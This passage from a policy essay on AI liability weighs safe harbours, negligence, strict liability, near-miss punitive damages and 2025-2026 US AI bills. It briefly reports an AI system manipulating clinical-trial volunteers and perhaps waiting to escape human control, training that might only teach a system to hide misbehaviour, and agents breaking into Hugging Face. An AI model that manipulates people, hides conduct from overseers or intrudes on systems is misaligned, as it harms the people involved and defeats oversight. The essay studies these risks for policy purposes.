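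With no safe harbour, the developer's cheapest choice is to ignore the standard and take the engineer's precaution. With one, it saves half a million dollars a year by adopting the standard and dropping the precaution, but the risk rises from 0.5% to 0.6%. Victims' expected damage rises from $50 million to $60 million, and their expected compensation falls from $10 million to zero. The developer would make the same switch whenever the precaution cost between $5 million and $10 million. If it cost less, the developer would keep it and decline the safe harbour, and if it cost more, the developer wouldn't have taken it even without the safe harbour.

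If the developer had to pay for all the damage, it would choose both. The last column is also the total cost to society, so the developer's cheapest choice would be the best one for everybody. This is the main economic argument for raising liability.

The table assumes that the developer pays a fixed share of the damage, whatever precautions it takes. That is roughly how strict liability works, but in a negligence suit a careful developer pays nothing. A precaution may therefore save the developer its whole liability if the jury would have expected it, but nothing if the jury would never have considered it.

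### Decisions that courts don't examine

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law misses the most important decisions. He writes that if he runs someone over in his SUV, the court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. He expects courts to treat AI the same way, looking at how a developer tested and safeguarded its model but not at whether it should have trained or released the model.

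Weil imagines that OpenAI does all the standard testing before releasing a model, which somebody then jailbreaks and uses to run a massive internet scam. He thinks OpenAI would probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. The families in the pathogen case are in a stronger position because the memo identified a fix. Weil worries about cases where nobody knew of a fix and the only adequate precaution was to wait for better science.

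Weil has the same objection to judging developers by official standards. In a 2024 letter to California lawmakers about SB 1047, a frontier AI bill that the governor later vetoed, Anthropic proposed that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practices or relevant standards and this materially contributed to the catastrophe. A developer that had met the standards would presumably not be liable, which comes close to a safe harbour. But Anthropic also described AI safety in the letter as a young field where best practices are still a matter of original research. Weil replies that if nobody knows how to make a model safe, following the best available methods may not be enough. He agrees with Anthropic that regulators are badly placed to write detailed rules, but concludes that developers should pay for harm "regardless of whether they followed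 best practices", because they know the most about their own systems and need a reason to use that knowledge.

Weil therefore wants courts to treat the creation of powerful, poorly understood AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Developers would then be strictly liable for the foreseeable harm that this danger caused. Ramakrishnan gives good reasons to expect courts to refuse, so a legislature would probably have to make the change.

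Weil responds to the worry that liability would slow innovation by arguing that if a model does more good than harm, its developer and customers can pay for the harm and still be better off. Expected liability would delay a release only when it came close to the benefits, and he thinks society should want the delay in that case. This argument holds only if developers can charge for most of the good their models do, and often they can't. If a model helps someone discover an antibiotic, many of the people who benefit will never pay the developer. A developer that paid for all the harm but collected only part of the benefit would hold back some models worth releasing. Weil makes a similar point about safety research, which he expects companies to underfund even if they have to pay for the harm they do, because everybody shares the results.

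His account of negligence also complicates the case against safe harbours. If developers that follow best practices rarely lose in court anyway, a safe harbour for them takes little away from victims. It also gives the developers little, so few would adopt an expensive standard to get it. Victims would lose much more if the standard fell well short of best practice, or if the legislature had already introduced strict liability.

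### Charging for near misses

Even strict liability adds no further incentive for caution once the damage exceeds what a developer and its insurers can pay. Weil wants courts to make developers pay for that excess earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a drug with dangerous side effects. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted the system to behave like this. Weil calls the case a near miss, because a system that understood its situation better might have behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control. Punitive damages would work as follows:

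1. The victims prove their case and receive ordinary compensation.
2. The court asks whether the decision to train or deploy the system also created a risk of a catastrophe too large for anyone to insure.
3. If so, it estimates the damage from such a catastrophe and how many near misses to expect for each one.
4. It divides the damage by the number of near misses and adds the result to the award.

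Oxford Law Blogs (2025) mentions an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a pandemic that expensive, so the expected damage is $16 billion a year. Suppose also that 1,000 near misses occur for every such pandemic, or one a year on average. If the court adds $16 billion to the award in each near miss, the developer expects to pay $16 billion a year, which equals the expected damage. The developer then has to reduce the risk or decide the model is worth the money.

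However, the developer can't pay more than it and its insurers can raise. If that limit were $20 billion for one case, they could pay the $16 billion. But if only 10 near misses occurred for every pandemic, each award would have to be $1.6 trillion, and they could pay little more than 1% of it. In general, the method can cover a catastrophe up to *N* times as large as the biggest award the developer could pay, where *N* is the number of near misses per catastrophe. Weil uses the same two ratios and accepts that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may have to approve AI models in advance, as they do drugs.

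American courts would also have to change how they use punitive damages, which they normally reserve for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that the Constitution would allow few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation. If the trial volunteers received $50 million between them, that guideline would allow about $450 million, not $16 billion. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe or the number of near misses that would precede it, and Weil wants safety researchers to work on this problem.

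Another problem is that the developer pays less whenever near misses become rarer, even if the catastrophe is as likely as before. In the clinical trial case, the developer could train the system to stop manipulation that victims notice. If that only taught the system to hide its behaviour, the developer would save money without making the public safer.

If Weil is right, though, legislators have to think carefully about which claims a safe harbour covers. A court could use a lawsuit over a small injury to charge the developer for catastrophic risk while the developer still had the money to pay. A safe harbour that blocked these lawsuits in return for a good standard on catastrophic risk would remove that opportunity.

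### Objections from California

In April 2025 the California Senate Judiciary Committee considered SB 813, whose competing certifiers Hopkins and her co-authors disliked. As introduced, the bill would have given an affirmative defence against claims for injury and property damage if a private body had certified the AI model or application. The defence would have failed only for intentional misconduct. The committee's analysis for the hearing, *SB 813* (2025), is very critical of the idea.

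The committee objects that immunity makes injured people bear losses they aren't responsible for. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems with certified self-driving software but puts cars that use it on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. The only penalty in the bill would fall on the certifier, which could lose its official designation.

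Supporters can reasonably reply that a good standard would leave fewer families in that position, but preventing other attacks does not compensate the families of the forty people killed in the railway station. A legislature could pay them from a public fund like the federal vaccine programme's, and charge adopters a fee to finance it. This would meet the objection about compensation, though a flat fee would give developers no reason to go beyond the standard.

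The committee also predicts a "check-the-box" approach to safety, in which a certified developer has little economic reason to keep looking for new dangers. A company that had deployed a certified model would have a reason not to look, because its findings might help prove that it had caused harm intentionally.

Supporters of safe harbours argue almost the opposite, that fear of lawsuits stops companies from looking for dangers. Both can be right, since a company may avoid looking whenever knowledge would hurt its legal position. But under negligence law, a company that avoids looking can still be liable for dangers it should have discovered, a risk that disappears when only intentional misconduct counts. On this point the committee has the better argument against SB 813 as introduced, though not against a safe harbour that withholds protection from careless companies or rewards companies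 for disclosing and fixing what they find.

The bill did contain some safeguards against box-ticking. Each certifier needed a plan that made developers disclose the risks they detected and the incidents they had, covered whistleblowers, and specified which model updates would require a new certificate. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) gives the general theory that immunity encourages companies to be fully open about their practices. All of this depends on how demanding the certifier is. Three California advocacy groups pointed out that a developer would keep its liability protection even after the certifier had begun to withdraw the certificate. In their hypothetical example, a certified armed drone accidentally shoots down an airliner, and the developer owes nothing because it did not mean to shoot down the plane.

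The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent plaintiffs, argued that courts don't need the bill. If a certifier sets a good standard, a developer can already tell the jury that it met the standard and so took reasonable care. If the standard is poor, the group said, victims shouldn't lose their claims because of it. This accurately describes the default rule, but it doesn't help a developer that wants to know before a release what a jury will expect.

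The bill's supporters mostly argued for having certifiers, not for letting a certificate defeat a victim's claim. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, praised independent experts who can adapt standards quickly, and a group of academics and civil society experts wrote that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies. The committee suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough reward for certification. In the earlier example, adopting the standard cost $15 million and saved $8 million in liability without any legal protection, so a certificate would have to bring in $7 million of extra profit a year to cover the difference. A company that sells to hospitals or the government might well earn that, but a developer that gives its models away would not.

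McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. A judge could set the presumption aside given contrary evidence, such as the engineer's memo. The amendment therefore restored most of the incentive to fix known problems, and it left certified developers with little more protection than the default rule already gave them.

### Proposals to raise liability

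The most far-reaching proposal comes from the Future of Life Institute, a group that called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In July 2026 it published a model bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. Under the bill, a plaintiff would have to prove that a frontier model caused catastrophic harm and that the defendant helped to develop it, but not that the defendant was careless or the model defective. Compliance with industry practice would not be a defence. The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness for at least 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It covers only companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations in a training run. Developers that release a model's weights would be liable for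 reasonably foreseeable catastrophes in the five years after release.

These thresholds would exclude the pathogen case, with its 40 deaths and 300 illnesses, unless the families could show that the attack on the station seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The families could still sue for negligence, because the bill does not affect other claims. Even if an attack were large enough to meet the thresholds, the plaintiffs would have to prove causation. The bill rules out the defence that the model acted autonomously, but it has no equivalent clause about criminal users, so a developer could still blame the attacker. The institute seems to want the bill to cover misuse, since its summary gives help with a bioweapon as an example.

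That summary, the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), defends strict liability partly by arguing that "victims can't prove what they can't see." Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues likewise find in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that many AI companies' secrecy about testing and safety measures makes it hard to establish liability after harm. In the pathogen case, the families' negligence claim depended on obtaining one memo.

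The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a companion bill, deals with secrecy differently. It would make frontier models products under state law, and plaintiffs would still have to prove a defect. But developers would have to keep their test results and incident reports for at least six years, and if they couldn't produce them, the court could assume that the missing records would have supported the plaintiff. Developers would gain much less from not writing things down. Compliance with a regulation or voluntary standard would not by itself defeat a claim.

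Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a federal bill in September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would let victims and attorneys general sue in federal court on any of four grounds:

- **Careless design.** The plaintiff must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. She can skip the alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable".
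- **Poor warnings.** She must prove that the developer carelessly failed to give adequate warnings or instructions about a risk that it knew of or should have foreseen.
- **Broken promises.** She must prove that the product didn't match an express promise about it.
- **Defective condition.** She must prove that the product was unreasonably dangerous when somebody used or misused it in a foreseeable way. The developer is liable even if it took every possible care.

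Whichever ground she sues on, she must also prove that the failure or defect caused her harm. The fix in the engineer's memo would probably count as a reasonable alternative design. The bill also covers financial loss, so the customer whom Ramakrishnan's AI sales agent defrauded might have a claim.

Under the bill, a product that broke a safety statute or regulation would automatically count as defective, at least for the risks that the rule addressed, while compliance would only be evidence in the developer's favour. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) calls this "biased" and questions what counts as a defect in software. The common law also gives violations more weight than compliance, though the bill goes further. The clause doesn't mention voluntary standards, so a developer would get no special treatment for following NIST's framework. The National Law Review reports complaints that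 the bill is vague and may stifle innovation, and notes that it would apply to harm done before it passed.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, included similar liability rules in a discussion draft she released in March 2026. Plaintiffs could sue for negligence, under strict liability or for breach of warranty, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). If a design was manifestly unreasonable, they wouldn't have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed. The draft would also repeal Section 230 after two years, although Hopkins and her co-authors doubt that it protects AI developers.

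The newest proposals concern AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code. On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties harmed by AI agents to sue the agents' developers.

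Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced a narrower bill on hacking by AI agents the same month. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would be liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

If developers are liable for failing to take reasonable safeguards, a government standard could help them by specifying which safeguards are reasonable. Higher liability also makes protection from it more valuable. If a developer that followed the standard were expected to cause $60 million of damage a year, full protection would remove $12 million of expected annual liability if courts made developers pay 20% of the damage, and $24 million if they made them pay 40%.

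## The case for binding rules instead of a voluntary trade

If a standard is worth following, a legislature can order developers to follow it. In the example above, the standard cost the developer $15 million a year but saved it only $8 million in liability. A safe harbour made adoption worthwhile by cancelling another $12 million a year of liability, at the victims' expense. A legal requirement would produce the same precautions without cancelling victims' claims. The public would have to pay for inspectors, though, and penalties would have to outweigh the savings from ignoring the requirement, which are $7 million a year for this developer. If inspectors caught half of all violations, the fine for each year of violation would have to exceed $14 million.

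### Lawsuits or rules

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) sets out the standard economic framework for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules. The choice depends on whether officials or private parties know more about the risk, whether those who cause harm can pay for it, whether anyone is likely to sue them, and what each system costs to run. Shavell concluded that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment should generally face direct regulation. His four tests do not all support the same choice for frontier AI.

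The best argument for relying on liability is that, as Weil argues, developers know the most about their own systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts much of this in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026. He writes that regulators often lack the information to decide well, and that a technology's effects are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. For that reason, Anthropic had until then mostly supported laws that made developers disclose their safety practices. Amodei thinks the risks are now clear enough for binding rules. His main evidence is the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April. He offers less evidence on biological weapons, saying only that those risks may soon follow.

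The other tests mostly favour rules, at least for catastrophes. A developer can compensate a defrauded customer but not the victims of a pandemic, and it may never face a suit. Families sued OpenAI after the Florida State University shooting because the suspect's alleged use of ChatGPT came to light. But if an unknown attacker got help with a pathogen from a downloaded model on his own computer, probably nobody would learn which model it was.

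Courts spend most of their money after somebody has been hurt, while a regulator has to pay inspectors every year. That difference would matter a great deal in an industry with thousands of companies. But Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, and suggests that government could assess so few companies faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could.

Shavell compared liability with regulation, not with a voluntary trade, but his tests also reveal a weakness in the trade. Developers who can't pay damages, or whose victims can't sue, already face little liability, so an offer to remove it is worth little to them. Where lawsuits work well, the offer is worth more, but the public loses the benefit of those lawsuits. The strength of a mandate, by contrast, depends on its penalties and inspectors, not on what a court would award.

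A mandate also reaches companies that would decline the trade. An article in Lawfare warns that one company's irresponsible practices could spread, because competition weakens the others' incentives to be careful. Amodei argues that even one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

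### Whether developers will look for risks

A developer's greater knowledge helps the public only if the developer looks for dangers, and Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage that. A test that reveals a dangerous ability can help victims prove that a harm was foreseeable, just as the engineer's memo in the pathogen case helps them prove carelessness. If the developer never ran the test, victims have to show what it would have found, which is difficult when nearly all the expertise is inside the companies.

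The problem is worst for risks that are expensive or impossible to fix. A developer gains from a test that reveals a danger it can remove cheaply, because it avoids both the harm and the lawsuit. But if the only remedy is to delay a profitable model for a year, the test may produce only evidence that could be used against the developer in court.

Strict liability would solve part of this, because the memo would do the developer less damage. But victims would still need to prove that the model contributed to the harm. The best evidence is often the developer's own record of what the user asked and how the model answered, so a developer might decide to keep fewer records.

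Most of Ramakrishnan's article defends negligence law, and he wants judges to extend it rather than go easier on developers. Under one of his proposals, a person injured by a model that clearly malfunctioned, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide, could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Missing records would then be less useful to the developer. The proposal might not help the families in the pathogen case, because a model that a user deceived has not so clearly malfunctioned.

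Ramakrishnan argues, though, that neither judges nor legislators could adequately solve the disclosure problem by changing the liability rules, so he also wants outsiders to have the power to investigate developers. His argument therefore counts against relying on liability alone and only partly supports a safe harbour. A developer that was sure of its protection could test more freely. But one that suspected its model could never meet the standard would have a strong reason to stay out of the scheme, and one that joined would have to investigate only what the standard required. A safe harbour could require adopters to open their files to an examiner, which would achieve some of what he wants, but only at the companies that agreed to it.

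Compulsory disclosure has a similar but milder problem, because a company may be less frank with a regulator if victims can later use its reports in court. A legislature could bar plaintiffs from using the reports but still let them obtain the underlying records and question the engineers. That would protect frankness while harming victims much less than a safe harbour would.

### The federal proposals of 2026

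In his June essay Amodei compared frontier models to aeroplanes, which can't carry passengers until they have passed official safety checks. He wants compulsory testing for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could do the testing itself or authorise and inspect private bodies to do it, and government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks.

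Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes detailed rules for companies that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents to a government agency within 15 days. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report and publish a review of it. To stop companies from picking lenient evaluators, the agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Under these rules, the engineer in the pathogen case could take her memo to the agency, and her employer could not lawfully punish her for it.

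The framework also rejects the trade outright, stating that compliance should not confer "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. Anthropic had proposed something close to a safe harbour in its 2024 letter on California's SB 1047.

The company has since given members of Congress a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes. Only the Commerce Department could stop a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. There would also have to be a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The attack on the railway station, with 40 people dead and 300 ill, would probably be large enough, but the department would have had to foresee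 it.

On November 30 Amodei published an outline that goes further. Developers would assess the risks of training and using models internally, and would give evaluators employee-like access. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that they might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and InfoCom reports that companies would remain liable in tort even if they complied.

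Congress has several proposals of its own. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have made developers with more than $500 million in revenue publish safety frameworks, ArcaMax reports. For three years, it would also have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models, possibly including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (SB 315). According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, state laws of general applicability would have survived. Negligence law is generally applicable, so victims could presumably still have sued, with compliance counting only as evidence of care. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it harmful on balance because it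 would have overridden so much state law.

The sponsors then moved the safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. Frontier developers would have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A new official in the Commerce Department would license those organisations, and the commerce secretary could suspend work that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). As introduced, the bill would have barred states from adding certain obligations. Trahan's November revision would keep state laws that give the public stronger protection (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

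*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares this revision with two newer proposals. It finds FRONTIER the least prescriptive of the three because FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards. The bill would require developers to plan, disclose and accept review, but not to reach any particular level of safety. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get official approval before releasing an advanced model, and it too relies on independent verification organisations.

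Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have drafted the strictest of the three, the SAFE AI Act. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Violators would face civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

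SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That clause fits the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face better than it fits the pathogen case, where a human carried out the attack and the model only gave advice. The families in the pathogen case would probably still have to sue for negligence.

Hashim and colleagues mention no liability rules in FRONTIER or MONITOR. If Congress passed either without any, the default rule would apply, under which a developer that broke a binding safety rule could be negligent for that alone, but obeying the rule would only be evidence of care. Victims would also face a risk, because courts sometimes hold that federal safety law displaces state tort claims that conflict with it. Anthropic wants Congress to rule out that displacement.

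In September, senators were considering another approach, which would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). An official would then decide, before any disaster, much the same question that a jury decides afterwards. Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable, so developers would have no clearer target than they have under negligence law.

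### Delay, votes and outdated rules

Critics of mandates say Congress is too slow. The Great American AI Act would have had to pass through as many as eight committees, so its sponsors split it into 11 bills. None had reached the House floor by mid-September, and Saxena quotes Obernolte calling the process "frustratingly slow". *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* is more optimistic, noting that the sponsors took only seven weeks to turn the core of their draft into the FRONTIER Act, but introducing a bill is easier than passing one. Even if Congress passed SAFE now, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

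Like a mandate, a strong safe harbour needs legislation, but it could be easier to pass because it gives the industry something in return.

Votes for binding rules are scarce. President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI. In the Congress that meets in January, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Even if every Democrat supported a mandate, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. SAFE has one Republican sponsor. A deal that combined binding rules with some protection from lawsuits might attract more Republican support, since the White House has already asked Congress to limit developers' liability for misuse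 by third parties.

Trump may object to new statutes more than to federal control. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalise his administration's current approach to approving models. They also report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

A mandate that did pass might still require the wrong things. The Institute for Law & AI argues that when experts disagree as widely as they do about AI, legislators may write rules that are too lax to work or too strict to be worth their cost. In *Be It Enacted*, published in Hyperdimensional in October 2025, Dean Ball proposed waiting instead. He suggested making large developers disclose how they manage risk, stopping states from passing certain kinds of AI law for three years, and leaving compensation to the common law. Ball had earlier complained about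 inexpert juries, but he now expected the common law to work well for at least a few years.

Congress can make rules binding without fixing their details permanently, by letting an agency update them. Anthropic's framework, for instance, would have the agency review at least once a year which developers the rules cover. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, warns in a statement on Capitol Releases against writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place". He made the remark while praising the FRONTIER Act, which would make outside review compulsory, so his objection is to fixed rules rather than binding ones.

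Bad standards are a problem for the voluntary trade too. Suppose officials choose the weak standard from the earlier example, which cuts the yearly risk only from 1% to 0.9%, and following it costs $15 million a year. It prevents $10 million of expected damage, so requiring it would waste $5 million a year. A developer offered full protection would still adopt it voluntarily, because adoption would be worth $20 million to the developer. A voluntary scheme avoids the waste only if the developer declines the offer, perhaps because it has found a cheaper method of its own and doesn't need the protection.

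Agencies also need enough staff. OpenAI's June proposal would make a CAISI evaluation compulsory before release, but Khan points out that CAISI could not block a model, and that the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity to finish evaluations on time.

### Rules with liability on top

Many supporters of binding rules, including Amodei and Ramakrishnan, also want to keep tort liability. A companion paper by Shavell (1984), *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, gives the economic reason. Rules alone don't reduce risk by the right amount because regulators lack perfect information, and liability alone doesn't because some injurers escape suit or can't pay. Using both is generally better. The rules guarantee some precautions even from a company that doesn't fear lawsuits, while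 liability encourages companies to take others the regulator never thought of.

The engineer's precaution from the earlier example costs $5.5 million a year and halves the risk, whether or not the developer also follows the $15 million standard. The table shows the developer's cheapest lawful choice under four legal rules, assuming courts otherwise make it pay 20% of any damage.

| Legal rule | Developer's choice | Yearly risk | Developer's yearly cost | Expected damage without compensation |
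|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only | Engineer's precaution | 0.5% | $15.5 million | $40 million |
| Voluntary standard, full protection for adopters | Standard | 0.6% | $15 million | $60 million |
| Compulsory standard, full protection | Standard | 0.6% | $15 million | $60 million |
| Compulsory standard, liability kept | Both | 0.3% | $26.5 million | $24 million |

A compulsory standard with full protection from liability does no better here than the voluntary trade, because the developer again has no financial reason to go beyond the standard. If the standard is compulsory and the developer stays liable, it takes both precautions, which costs society the least. But the developer then pays $11 million a year more than under liability alone, and a small company might not survive that. Most of the federal proposals therefore concentrate their duties on the largest developers.

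The result also depends on the developer's actual liability. Once the developer has met the standard, the engineer's precaution prevents a further $30 million of expected damage a year. The precaution is therefore worth $5.5 million to the developer only if courts would make it pay for at least 18% of that damage. Below that share, the developer would do only what the rules required.

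## Whether liability reaches catastrophic misuse

The examples so far have mostly assumed that courts would make a developer pay for 20% of the damage its model helps to cause. The share is probably far lower for catastrophic misuse, in which someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause mass casualties or very large economic damage. Protection from liability would then be worth much less.

RAND's 2024 primer *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* discusses duty, causation and misuse by third parties separately, and a victim's claim can fail on any of them.

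### What courts have decided so far

American courts have ruled on few claims about harm from general-purpose AI, and most of those rulings came before either side had presented evidence. According to a guide for AI companies on the legal site Mondaq, courts have not yet adopted a general theory of what developers owe the public or of what makes a chatbot defective.

The most informative ruling is still the May 2025 one in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over a teenager's suicide. The boy's mother argued that the company's control over its chatbot gave it a special duty to protect him, but the judge noted that she had cited no authority for this. The judge did find another basis for a duty of care, which was that the company had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app to the public and was in a position to control that risk.

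She also treated the app as a product, but only for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages. Courts generally don't regard ideas or information as products. In 2002 a federal appeals court rejected product liability claims that video games, films and websites had led a boy to kill. This distinction makes a claim harder for the families in the pathogen case, because the attacker got information from the model. They would have to argue that the model's safeguards were defective rather than its answers.

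A California judge made a similar distinction in a social media case in June 2026. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, the judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube because there was substantial evidence that design features had harmed the plaintiff, regardless of what content she saw. Meta expects to win on appeal.

OpenAI has also relied on the First Amendment in the Florida State University litigation. A victim's widow replied in October that free speech does not protect the company's conduct (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The judge in *Garcia* was "not prepared", at an early stage of that case, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

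When a federal judge let the murder-suicide suit by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate continue in April 2026, he decided only whether it overlapped too much with the case in state court (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). But he observed that a failure-to-warn claim depends on what the company knew, or should have known, about the particular risk. Evidence that OpenAI expected some users to harm themselves might therefore not prove that it expected some to kill others.

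The activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately built bias against him into its AI model. He learned of the supposed bias from the chatbot itself, Claims Journal (2026) reports. In July a judge called the theory "sensational" but declined to reject it before the two sides had exchanged evidence. In May 2025 a Georgia court dismissed a radio host's defamation claim against OpenAI without a trial, partly because he hadn't shown that the company was careless.

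By September 2026, OpenAI faced over 50 lawsuits for wrongful death and other harm to consumers, including 30 new ones over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). A San Francisco court is handling 12 others together. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) describes eight of them, five of which are wrongful death claims.

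Florida's attorney general also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, and eight more attorneys general sued the company on October 14 (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). Those eight suits mainly concern children and other vulnerable users. They could cost OpenAI a great deal without settling whether a developer must pay when a terrorist uses its model.

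### Strangers and criminals

Most victims of a catastrophe will never have used the model. Soelberg's mother was in that position. Her estate's lawyers argue that ChatGPT turned her son against her and that she couldn't protect herself from a danger she couldn't see (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025).

The first Tumbler Ridge suit instead alleges that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and was negligent in not telling the authorities (Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026)). American law generally imposes no duty to warn or rescue a stranger. The best-known exception dates from 1976, when California's Supreme Court held that psychotherapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients threaten. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026)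 reports that OpenAI told the court in November that it should not be held to this standard.

If OpenAI wins that argument, the families in the pathogen case could still sue, because their complaint is that the developer's model helped the attacker, not that the developer failed to call the police. Under the reasoning in *Garcia*, a company that creates a risk has a duty to control it, even if it has no special relationship with the user or the victims.

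The size of the disaster could be a bigger obstacle. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair. Such a judge might let the families of 40 victims sue but hesitate if there were 400,000 victims.

The attacker's crime is a weaker defence for a developer that skipped a precaution meant to stop criminals. A hotel that puts no locks on its bedroom doors can't easily blame the burglar, because locks are meant to keep burglars out. The safeguards in the pathogen case are also meant to stop criminals. A government standard would strengthen this argument against every developer, including those that declined to adopt it. Once CAISI has told the industry to test whether models help with a certain laboratory technique, no developer can easily call that help unforeseeable. Publishing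 a standard may therefore raise the liability of companies that ignore it, which would make the safe harbour more attractive.

The argument is harder to make when a model is dangerous only because it is useful, as in Ramakrishnan's example of a model that taught programming to someone who later became a thief. Many catastrophic cyberattacks would fall between that example and the pathogen case, because a model that finds software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them.

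A New York case may show how courts treat users' wrongdoing. Ashley St. Clair alleges that users got xAI's chatbot to alter photographs of her into sexually explicit images. *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (Stone, 2026) reports that she has sued only the developer and that the complaint doesn't name the users. A win for her would help victims of other misuse only to a limited extent, because the chatbot itself made the harmful images in her case, whereas the attacker in the pathogen case still had to do the laboratory work.

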